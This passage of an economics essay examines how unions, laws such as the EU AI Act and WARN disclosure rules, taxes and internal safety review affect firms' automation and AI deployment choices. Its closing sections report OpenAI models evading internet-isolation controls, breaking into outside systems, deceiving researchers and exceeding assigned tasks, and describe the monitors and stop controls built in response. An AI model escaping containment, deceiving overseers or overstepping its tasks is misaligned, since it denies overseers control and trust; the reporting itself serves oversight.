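Only the largest firm, the multinational carmaker Uno Motors, had a union. Another large unionised manufacturer had already tried cobots and failed because workers didn't trust what the company would do with the cobots later. Uno's managers worried about similar friction and began with jobs that people find hard to do well, such as spotting tiny oil leaks and checking electrical connections on a fast-moving line. A missed fault can cost $7,000 per vehicle, which is often the entire profit. At one plant, failed connections had been the biggest warranty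 problem, but there were none for three months after the cobots arrived. Uno put the inspection cells in six engine and transmission plants, and in 2019 it announced a centre to train workers in the new technology.

The union may have influenced what Uno automated without asking for anything, because managers expected trouble if they started elsewhere. Researchers who counted only formal demands and vetoes would miss this influence. But with $7,000 at stake, starting with inspection would also have made sense at a firm without a union.

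Duo Global Technologies, a parts maker with fewer than 100 employees and no union, bought 12 cobots in four years. The first one earned back its cost in four months. On large jobs, daily output rose from about 1,600 parts to 3,400, partly because the firm added an unstaffed third shift. Duo's lead engineer taught the production and maintenance teams to program the cobots, and those teams are now in charge of future installations. These workers seem to have more say over the next robot than Uno's do, although management could take that away. The third firm, a maker of vehicle badges called Trio, also had no union and went furthest in treating cobots as co-workers.

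The comparison shows that workers can have a lot of influence without a union, but the firms differ too much in size and products for it to show what difference a union makes.

### Representation and robots across Europe

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 European establishments and found that those with a union body, works council or similar representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced digital tools. If employee representatives mostly blocked automation, these workplaces should have been less likely to use robots. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), covers 28 countries and reports the same result for robots. Representation was also associated with the use of AI for data analysis.

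The data show each establishment at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. Size alone could create a link like this. Suppose 1,000 small plants and 1,000 large ones differ as follows, and representation has no effect on robots at all:

| | Plants with representation | Plants that use robots |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 5% |
| Large | 80% | 25% |

Of the 1,000 plants with representation, 800 are large and 21 percent use robots. Of the 1,000 without it, 200 are large and 9 percent use robots. Representation appears to more than double the use of robots, but it has no effect, because the difference comes from plant size.

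Comparing plants of the same size would solve this problem. The economists describe their 2020 results as conditional correlations, meaning they compared establishments with similar recorded characteristics. But a survey can't record every difference. For example, a well-run company may get on better with its works council and also be better at installing robots.

The influence may also run in both directions. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) models workplaces where employees end up with either both representation and jobs that are hard to automate, or neither. If employers design jobs differently where workers are represented, researchers can't treat the jobs as fixed and study only how representation affects the use of robots.

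Even if representation leads to more robots, it could do so for reasons workers dislike. Unions often raise wages, which makes machines more attractive to employers. Belloc and colleagues instead favor the explanation that representation improves workplace practices so that people and new technology work better together. Their 2022 version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, supports this with evidence of more training and process innovation, and finds no evidence of job losses. If higher wages were the main reason for the robots, one would expect at least some job losses.

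Legal size thresholds could provide a better test. In Germany, for example, a works council's right to approve transfers applies only in companies with more than 20 employees. Companies with 19 and 23 employees are otherwise much alike, so a jump or drop in robot use at the threshold would be fairly good evidence that this right affects automation, provided no other rule starts at the same size and companies don't stay small to avoid this one.

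On current evidence, worker representation probably doesn't reduce robot use much, and may increase it. The figures don't show whether it changes which tasks the robots do.

### Better decisions or protected jobs

The best argument for involving workers is that they know what the business case leaves out. If a firm tests an AI agent only on clean invoices, any clerk could tell the analyst how many invoices are messy, and those can be enough to turn a projected saving into a loss. Greco reports that Thomas Kochan, who studies work and employment at MIT, told a 2019 workshop there that manufacturers who rushed to automate without drawing on their workers' knowledge ended up going more slowly and gaining less.

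But a clerk who expects to lose her job has a reason to exaggerate how messy the invoices are, and the analyst has a reason not to believe her. She also has no reason to mention a step that software could easily take over. If her job is guaranteed, her warning is more credible and she is more likely to suggest what to automate. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, managers and union leaders discuss why they want a technology long before they choose one, and employees whose jobs disappear get a year to retrain for another. Hal Ruddick, who represents a group of unions there, said at a workshop that taking away the fear of unemployment "really helps unleash the engagement of employees". This makes sense, but the MIT economist Paul Osterman noted at the same workshop that little research had examined whether involving workers improves business results.

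The best argument against giving unions a say in automation is that the outcome also affects people they don't represent. A union answers to its current members, not to customers who would pay less if the work were automated or people who might get a job there in five years. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, describes the common view that resistance to new technology comes from groups defending their own interests at society's expense.

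A simple model shows when members gain from resisting. Suppose that a firm's price falls in line with its labour cost per unit and that wages stay the same. If output per hour rises by a factor of $g$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly customers respond to price, employment changes by a factor of

$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

If output per hour doubles, employment rises by 41 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, because customers buy so much more, but falls by 29 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Workers therefore have the most reason to resist automation where customers hardly respond to price, often because they have no alternative. Those customers also can't avoid the higher price if the union succeeds.

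But resistance to automation doesn't always make society poorer. If a clerk earns more than she could elsewhere, software that replaces her can save the firm money and still leave the economy worse off. A union that blocked the purchase would prevent that loss, though the firm's customers might pay more.

Much also depends on what the union asks for. A ban on a machine keeps the firm's old costs in place, and customers keep paying them. Retraining or severance pay is a one-time cost, and the machine can still lower prices afterward. A no-layoff promise, like the one at General Motors and Ford, falls between the two. The company can install the robots, but if it has no other work for the people they replace, it will shrink its workforce by not hiring. Part of the loss then falls on young people who would otherwise have gotten jobs there.

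## Whether legal duties change what managers choose

Unlike a no-layoff promise, which binds only the company that signs it, a law usually binds the company's rivals too, so a company that obeys it is less likely to lose orders as a result. But a legal duty can change an automation decision only if somebody in the company knows about it and expects bad consequences from ignoring it.

### How a lawsuit enters a business case

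An analyst can treat a possible lawsuit like any other uncertain cost and multiply its probability by the amount at stake. Suppose an AI system has a probability $p$ of causing harm worth $H$ to outsiders in a given year, and the company has to pay for the harm in a share $s$ of such cases. Then

$$\text{expected liability}=p\times s\times H$$

while the expected harm is $p\times H$. Unless $s$ is 1, part of the harm stays out of the business case.

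Suppose a company could save €250,000 a year by letting AI reject weak job applications. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the AI unfairly rejects a whole group of applicants, such as older people, and costs those applicants €10 million in lost wages. Applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down, so assume the company has to pay in only one such case in ten. A yearly audit would cost €80,000 and reduce the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent.

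| | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving, minus the cost of the audit | €250,000 | €170,000 |
| Expected liability | €50,000 | €10,000 |
| Result for the company | +€200,000 | +€160,000 |
| Expected harm to applicants | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Result for the company and applicants together | −€250,000 | +€70,000 |

(Compensation only moves money from the company to the applicants, so it drops out of the last row.)

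The company is financially better off without the audit, even though the audit would prevent €400,000 of expected harm for €80,000. It would pay for the audit only if it expected to compensate applicants in more than one in five cases. A law can change the decision by making harm easier to discover and prove, by adding a fine, or by requiring the audit.

Harm in the distant future counts for even less. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a €10 million judgment five years from now has a present value of €6.8 million, but at 25 percent it is only €3.3 million. The high hurdle rates that discourage companies from buying machines also reduce the weight they give to lawsuits that are years away. A company worth €3 million also can't pay a €10 million judgment, so it has little reason to worry about the last €7 million.

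Buying a system from a vendor doesn't necessarily remove the employer's legal risk. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that courts are letting claims against vendors go ahead, including one against the software company Workday, but that the employer still has to answer for the outcome.

Liability also covers only harm that the law treats as a wrong. If a clerk is lawfully dismissed because software replaces her, and she then earns €10,000 a year less, her employer owes her at most notice and severance pay. Her loss affects the business case only if it hurts the company in another way, for example because customers object or good applicants stay away. Concern for reputation restrains companies most when outsiders can see the harm and take their business elsewhere. Rejected applicants usually can't see it,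 and may never have been customers.

### An experiment with American managers

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested whether managers change their plans when reminded of the law. A more detailed earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes an online survey in August 2019 of 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees. The managers worked in healthcare, retail and wholesale, or the car and transport industries.

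All of them read that early users of AI were already benefiting from it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five groups of similar size. The control group read that managers would have to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other groups read about one of the following:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies disclose how they built and used their AI systems, and report the effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency.
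- The regulator for their own industry. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve AI products before sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require retailers to assess and disclose the effects of their AI. Managers in the car and transport industries read that the road safety agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation.
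- Existing law, under which a company can already be liable for negligent use of AI or for discrimination in hiring and firing.
- California's privacy law, which was about to take effect.

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues on a five-point scale, divided an imaginary AI budget, and said how they would change their staff.

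The last four columns of the table show how far each text moved a manager who would otherwise have been at the 50th percentile of concern. Numbers in bold are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Text | Change in number of processes with AI | Safety | Privacy | Bias | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | **−0.55** | **59th** | 50th | 52nd | 52nd |
| The industry's regulator | −0.39 | **62nd** | 54th | 56th | **59th** |
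| Existing law | **−0.62** | **60th** | **59th** | 50th | 56th |
| Privacy law | **−0.44** | **58th** | **59th** | 55th | 56th |

The general AI law reduced planned adoption by about 16 percent, and the reminder of existing law reduced it by about 18 percent. Concern about safety rose in every group. Only the text about the industry's regulator came close to having a clear effect on concern about bias. None of the texts clearly made managers more concerned about layoffs and other labour issues, which isn't very surprising, because none of the laws would have made a company pay for replacing people with AI.

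Lee and colleagues suggest that rules from an industry's own regulator put managers off less than a general law does because managers associate them with lower costs. The general law named no agency to enforce it, so managers couldn't easily guess what it would require. The researchers also attribute the effect of existing law to uncertainty, because managers seem not to have thought about lawsuits until they read about them.

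This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that general regulation deters managers more. The two effects differ by 0.17 processes, which is smaller than the standard error of either one. The regulator's effect could be anything from a reduction of almost 0.9 processes to a slight increase. The texts also differed in ways other than how general they were, since one of the three regulators promised to remove barriers.

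The results by industry are more informative, though the groups are smaller. In retail, all four texts reduced planned adoption by roughly a quarter, so a familiar regulator didn't lessen the effect. In healthcare, the text about the FDA had almost no effect, although approval before sale is the strictest of the rules. Healthcare managers are used to the FDA and may have already allowed for it in their plans. None of the texts had a clear effect in the car and transport industries.

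Most of the reduction came from firms with revenue below $10 million. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have exempted most of them, since it covered companies with revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. These managers may have reacted more to the idea of regulation than to the bill's requirements.

Managers who read about the general law would also put 3 percentage points more of their AI budgets into AI strategy, and much of that seems to come from training for current employees. Reminders of existing law and privacy law made managers want to hire more managers. Regulation may therefore shift influence from those who have to work with the AI to the people who interpret the regulation.

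*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, acknowledges that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The survey took about seven minutes, and managers didn't have to justify their answers to a finance director. Of the managers, 77 percent said their business already used machine learning, although the text they had just read put the share of companies with any AI at 47 percent, so many probably had a loose idea of what counts. In 2019 they also couldn't have had today's AI agents in mind. A manager who knows that rivals are using such agents might give up much less AI because of a law, or might worry more about lawsuits because an agent can do more damage.

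### What the EU's AI Act requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work. Most duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, monitor employees' performance, or judge whether a person should get a loan. An AI agent that processes invoices normally isn't high-risk, even if it replaces ten clerks. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to rate the remaining clerks.

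Article 26 of the Act lists what a deployer of a high-risk system has to do:

- Follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.
- Put people with the necessary training and authority in charge of overseeing the system.
- Monitor the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, stop using it if it seems to pose a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents.
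- Tell employees and their representatives before using the system on them at work.
- Tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. A private manufacturer that uses AI to reject job applicants doesn't have to make this assessment.

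In the hiring example, if the required oversight takes a quarter of the time of a recruiter who costs €60,000 a year, the yearly saving falls by €15,000, which isn't enough to stop the project. The required records and notices would help rejected applicants prove their case, so the company would expect to pay more often. A large company that breaks Article 26 also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the audit removed a 1 percent yearly chance of a €15 million fine, it would save an expected €150,000 a year, more than it costs.

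But the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

| Rule for deployers | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons) | February 2025 |
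| Support for employees' AI literacy | February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| Transparency, such as disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Bans on using AI to make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, managing staff and judging creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

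In December 2026, a company that uses AI to reject job applicants has no duty under Article 26 of the EU AI Act to oversee the system or tell its employees about it. Other laws still apply, including those on discrimination, data protection and, in Germany, the rights of works councils. Companies need to do little to meet the Act's AI literacy duty, since they no longer have to bring anyone up to a particular level.

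Systems launched before 2 December 2027 get a further exemption. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although AI for public authorities has to comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company could apparently buy an old hiring system in 2029 and avoid the duties. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, but AI improves quickly, so many customers will probably want the newer version anyway. An unusually large number of hiring system launches in November 2027 would be good evidence that the duties affect what companies choose.

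There is little evidence of what companies have done, and it comes from interviews held before the postponement. In *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), ten participants either didn't know the Act or had taken no specific steps to comply with it, and all ten said it had not yet noticeably affected how their companies used AI. An eleventh kept it in mind when working with AI models.

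Some of the large organisations in *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) had already begun to respond to the Act. One participant's legal staff reviewed each proposed use of AI with the Act in mind, and another's organisation was changing how it operated. But a third participant wasn't aware that anyone had considered the Act. Neither study shows whether a company dropped a project or chose a different technology because of the law.

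### Tax on machines and wages

Tax rules can indirectly affect whether a company chooses people or machines. A company deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. It usually spreads the deduction for a machine's price over the machine's life, which is worth less because the later deductions come years after the purchase. Some governments let companies deduct the whole price at once, as the United States does for most new equipment.

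The €500,000 robot cell from the earlier example saves €140,000 a year for eight years. With a 25 percent tax on profits and a hurdle rate of 20 percent, its net present value is about −€37,000 if the company deducts the cost at €62,500 a year, and about +€28,000 if it deducts the full cost immediately. The total tax over the eight years is the same, but immediate deduction lets the company pay more of it later. The company would buy the cell under either rule if its hurdle rate were 8 percent, and would reject it under both if the rate were 25 percent.

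If a company can deduct the full cost of a robot immediately, the tax treatment is much like that of wages. Payroll taxes can still lead the company to choose the robot, because they raise the cost of a worker but not of a robot. Depreciation rules matter little for an AI agent rented by the month, since the company can normally deduct the fee straight away.

### New York's question about automation

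Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) notices of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. A company that ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). In December 2026, Giella reported that no company had yet cited AI in a notice.

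Yet companies across the United States have attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in 2026, or 21 percent of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A few large employers could account for most of those cuts. But even if only 2 percent of companies had cut jobs because of AI, the chance that none of 160 companies had done so would be about 4 percent.

Some companies are therefore probably leaving the box empty when they should tick it. They may be honestly unsure, because the state added the question without amending the law, so it isn't clear whether they have to answer or whether AI must be the only cause. Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Naming AI on a government form also gains companies little and mostly invites questions from politicians and unions. Some of the job cuts that companies publicly attribute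 to AI may also be AI washing.

The question also comes too late to affect most decisions, since a company answers it after deciding on the layoffs. Fear of publicity could influence the company's next decision, but there is no sign of that so far.

California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that requires companies to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law takes effect in July 2027 and doesn't change the 60-day notice period or the penalties (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). New York's legislature passed a bill in June that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing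 of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

Another New York proposal would go much further and give workers who lose their jobs to automation either a 90-day transition, with continued work or equivalent pay, or retraining. For ten clerks who earn $60,000 a year, 90 days' pay comes to about $148,000. An automation project's sponsor would have to include that cost in the business case, whereas ticking a box adds nothing to it.

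California's law will at least allow a better test of disclosure. Once it takes effect, researchers could look for companies that lay off the same kind of staff in California and New York at the same time. If these companies cite AI in California but leave the box empty in New York, the wording of the rule determines what they admit. To learn whether disclosure changes what companies automate, researchers would have to check whether a company replaces fewer people in California, where it has to give the reason, than in similar offices elsewhere.

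## Whether safety review inside a firm changes a deployment

In the hiring example, an €80,000 audit would prevent €400,000 of expected harm to applicants, but the company saves money by skipping it. Someone inside the company could still argue for the audit. Their success depends on when they hear about the project, who has to listen to them, and whether they can stop the project.

### Seven points at which a project can change

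Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' refund requests and issue refunds. Safety staff, or anyone worried about customers and clerks, could change the project at seven points.

| Point | Who usually has to agree | Evidence that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | The sponsor and the department head | Records showing that refunds are slow for another reason, such as late warehouse reports |
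| Choosing a vendor | Purchasing, IT and legal staff | Tests on the shop's own difficult cases, or a vendor's refusal to disclose past incidents |
| Writing the business case | Finance staff | The cost of wrong refusals to customers, and the hours clerks will spend checking |
| Approval | An executive or the board, and sometimes a works council | An objection that the sponsor hasn't answered, or a cheap safeguard that the plan leaves out |
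| Setting limits for the pilot | The sponsor, IT and risk staff | The worst thing the agent could do with the permissions it would get |
| Permission to expand | Whoever approved the pilot | Error rates on easy and difficult cases, and near misses |
| Stopping the agent | Whoever is on duty, ideally without asking the sponsor | A serious error, or a failure of the monitoring |

Job titles vary, and in a small firm the owner may fill every row.

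A firm can act on an objection most easily early on, when there is the least evidence for it. Before the shop has chosen a vendor, it can easily drop the idea, but it doesn't know how often the agent will be wrong. A year later it has that evidence, but the agent is harder to drop because the clerks who used to handle refunds have left.

A pilot with tight limits helps contain losses. If the agent can pay out at most €2,000 a day, customers who learn to trick it can take no more than that before someone checks the figures the next morning.

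Before expanding, the shop needs more evidence than one might think. If a pilot of $n$ typical cases produces no serious error, the highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 flawless refunds, the agent could still be getting 1 percent seriously wrong, which is 600 a year if the shop handles 60,000. To rule out more than six serious errors a year, the shop would need 30,000 flawless cases, or half a year's refunds. It will probably have to expand the agent's use in steps and keep clerks checking in the meantime.

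### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat had been streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised several decisions Uber had made before the crash.

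Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Then Uber installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people per car.

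The tablet made it easier to take notes, but the driver now had to look away from the road to enter them, and nobody sat next to her who might notice a hazard or see her using a phone.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because it was worried that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other. Uber's system was weaker than Volvo's in some respects. When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the crash, it didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

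The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. Its designers hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

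There was a case for each of these choices. A car that brakes hard at every false alarm is dangerous too. But all these choices relied on an attentive driver, and Uber had evidence that its drivers weren't always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from inside the cars to catch 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained nine. Supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone had reported a problem, so there were probably more violations. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked video of the driver involved in the crash.

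Nobody had the full-time job of acting on this evidence. The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also supposed to manage safety, despite having no experience in it. The person responsible for running the tests was therefore also supposed to object to a change that allowed more of them. A separate safety manager might also have agreed to the change, since the tablet looked like an improvement, but would have had less reason to want more cars on the road.

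Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even 50,000 trips without a death would show only that the risk of a death was probably below one in 17,000 per trip. Any trips from before the autumn of 2017 also had a second person in the car, so they are weak evidence about the risk with only one person.

### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car carried two people again. A camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.

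Volvo's emergency braking now stays on. Uber solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radar and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. If a reviewer had insisted on a solution in 2017, Uber might have found one then, though this would have caused some delay. Uber also removed the one-second wait. In its own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg.

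Uber set up a separate safety department and hired experienced people to run it. It moved the staff responsible for training and operational safety out of the operations department. Any employee can now report a concern and ask for the tests to stop, although this is weaker than having the right to stop them. The investigators concluded that the changes had begun to address the problems.

It isn't clear how much of this the new safety department achieved. A death, a suspended permit and a federal investigation would have made most companies more cautious, whoever was in charge of safety. Critics of safety review would point out that the slower tests also had a drawback, because a car learns much less about city traffic on a one-mile loop.

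### Staff who can only advise

Uber had nobody whose main job was to object, but having such a person isn't always enough. In 2023 Ali, Christin and colleagues published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention because their colleagues were working towards product launches. Their companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Employees who raised a problem often took a considerable personal risk.

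Two years earlier, Rakova and colleagues had found in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* that companies often dealt with such concerns only after outside pressure, such as bad press.

Safety review staff mostly advise. They can delay a product if the launch requires their signature, or if they can persuade an executive senior to the product's sponsor. Otherwise the sponsor can go ahead despite their objections. Both studies relied on interviews with these staff, who may notice the warnings that managers ignored more than the ones that quietly led to a change. Both also predate the AI agents that companies now have to approve.

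A committee can make it less risky for employees to object, because the objection no longer comes from one person. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release, but it can't block a release by itself, because the company's leadership decides whether to approve the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees that decision.

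A committee of OpenAI's board may be able to change a deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve what the company does, including whether to halt a release. When directors make safety decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this removes one reason to overrule a safety objection.

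OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Other companies could easily copy this rule. If Uber had written in 2017 that its tests were acceptable as long as two people were in the car, removing one of them would have meant reopening the decision.

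### OpenAI's three stages

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI research model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the current procedure.

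OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for their ordinary work | Tests of its behaviour, filters against misuse, monitoring |
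| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The same tests and filters on a larger scale, and investigations of misuse afterwards |

Moving a model from research to staff use is a big step at OpenAI because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and whether monitors can tell what it is doing. One test replays records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, the company runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

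The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, wording that doesn't specify how many it sees. The board's committee oversees the decisions.

The main advantage of deploying in stages is that each stage produces evidence for the next. In July 2026, OpenAI paused staff access to a model that could work on a problem for a very long time. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company had revealed behaviour that earlier tests missed. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its isolated environment. The company later restored limited access. If it had released the model to the public straight after the tests, its customers would have discovered this behaviour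 instead.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

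This is the clearest case here of a safety check changing a deployment before anyone outside the company was hurt, though it is less clear that the safety staff's influence decided the outcome. An agent that lies and ignores instructions is also a bad product, so a manager who cared only about sales might have cancelled it too. OpenAI had just had a very public breach, and another would have been hard to explain.

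### How quickly a company can stop

On 20 September, an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

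OpenAI now has a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. But someone still has to give the order, so the Control Room wouldn't have saved much time if most of the two and a half hours went on deciding what to do. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making a training job stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

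The online shop could likewise decide in advance that its refund agent stops if it pays the same customer three times in a day, and let the clerk on duty restart it. Then nobody would have to call the sponsor at midnight to ask whether a problem is serious enough to stop the agent.

A company can also approve an agent's riskier actions one at a time. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to run a tool called Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous operations back to the user. If the shop sent the largest 5 percent of its refunds to a clerk, and each took two minutes, the checks would take 100 hours a year. That is a small amount of time for keeping a person in charge of the refunds where mistakes would be most expensive, provided the clerk actually reads them.

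Most of what is known about these procedures comes from OpenAI itself, and the November version is too new to have a track record. An ordinary company has less control than OpenAI because it buys a finished model and can't see how the model behaved in training. It can still decide what the agent may access, who uses it first and when it has to stop.

### Authority, budget and delay

Many managers experience safety review mainly as a delay. In an IBM survey, 75 percent reported delays from governance, risk or compliance. OpenAI's new controls increase the computing it needs during development by 20 percent and will lengthen the time between releases, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company also paused some of its most advanced training for a total of about three and a half weeks in August and September.

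Safety staff tend to answer that review works only if reviewers have enough authority and money. Both sides can be right about the same company. Let $q$ be the chance that a project has a serious fault, $d$ the share of such faults that reviewers find, $a$ the share of their objections that the company acts on, and $H$ the harm from a fault. If $D$ is the cost of the delay and $S$ the reviewers' pay, the review is worth

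$$V=q\,d\,a\,H-D-S$$

Suppose the refund agent has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault that would cause €4 million of harm, and the reviewers find 80 percent of such faults. The review takes €20,000 of staff time and delays the launch by a month, which costs the shop €100,000.

| | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop acts on every objection | €160,000 | €120,000 | +€40,000 |
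| The sponsor ignores half of them | €80,000 | €120,000 | −€40,000 |
| Reviewers have full authority but time to find only 40 percent of faults | €80,000 | €120,000 | −€40,000 |

A review without authority or budget costs as much as one that has both, but prevents half as much harm. A manager at a company with such a review may be right that it mostly adds delay, but the company could shorten the delay instead of abolishing the review. If the reviewers joined while the company was still choosing a vendor, they could do much of their work alongside everyone else's. Cutting the delay to a week would make the review worthwhile in all three rows.

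As in the hiring example, the result also depends on whose losses count. If half of the €4 million falls on customers who are never compensated, the shop loses €40,000 on the review even when it acts on every objection.

Reviewers with the authority to block projects may be too strict if they fear the blame for a disaster. If the shop's reviewers had full authority and wrongly blocked 5 percent of sound projects worth €1 million each, the shop would lose an expected €47,500 per project, more than the €40,000 it gains from the review.

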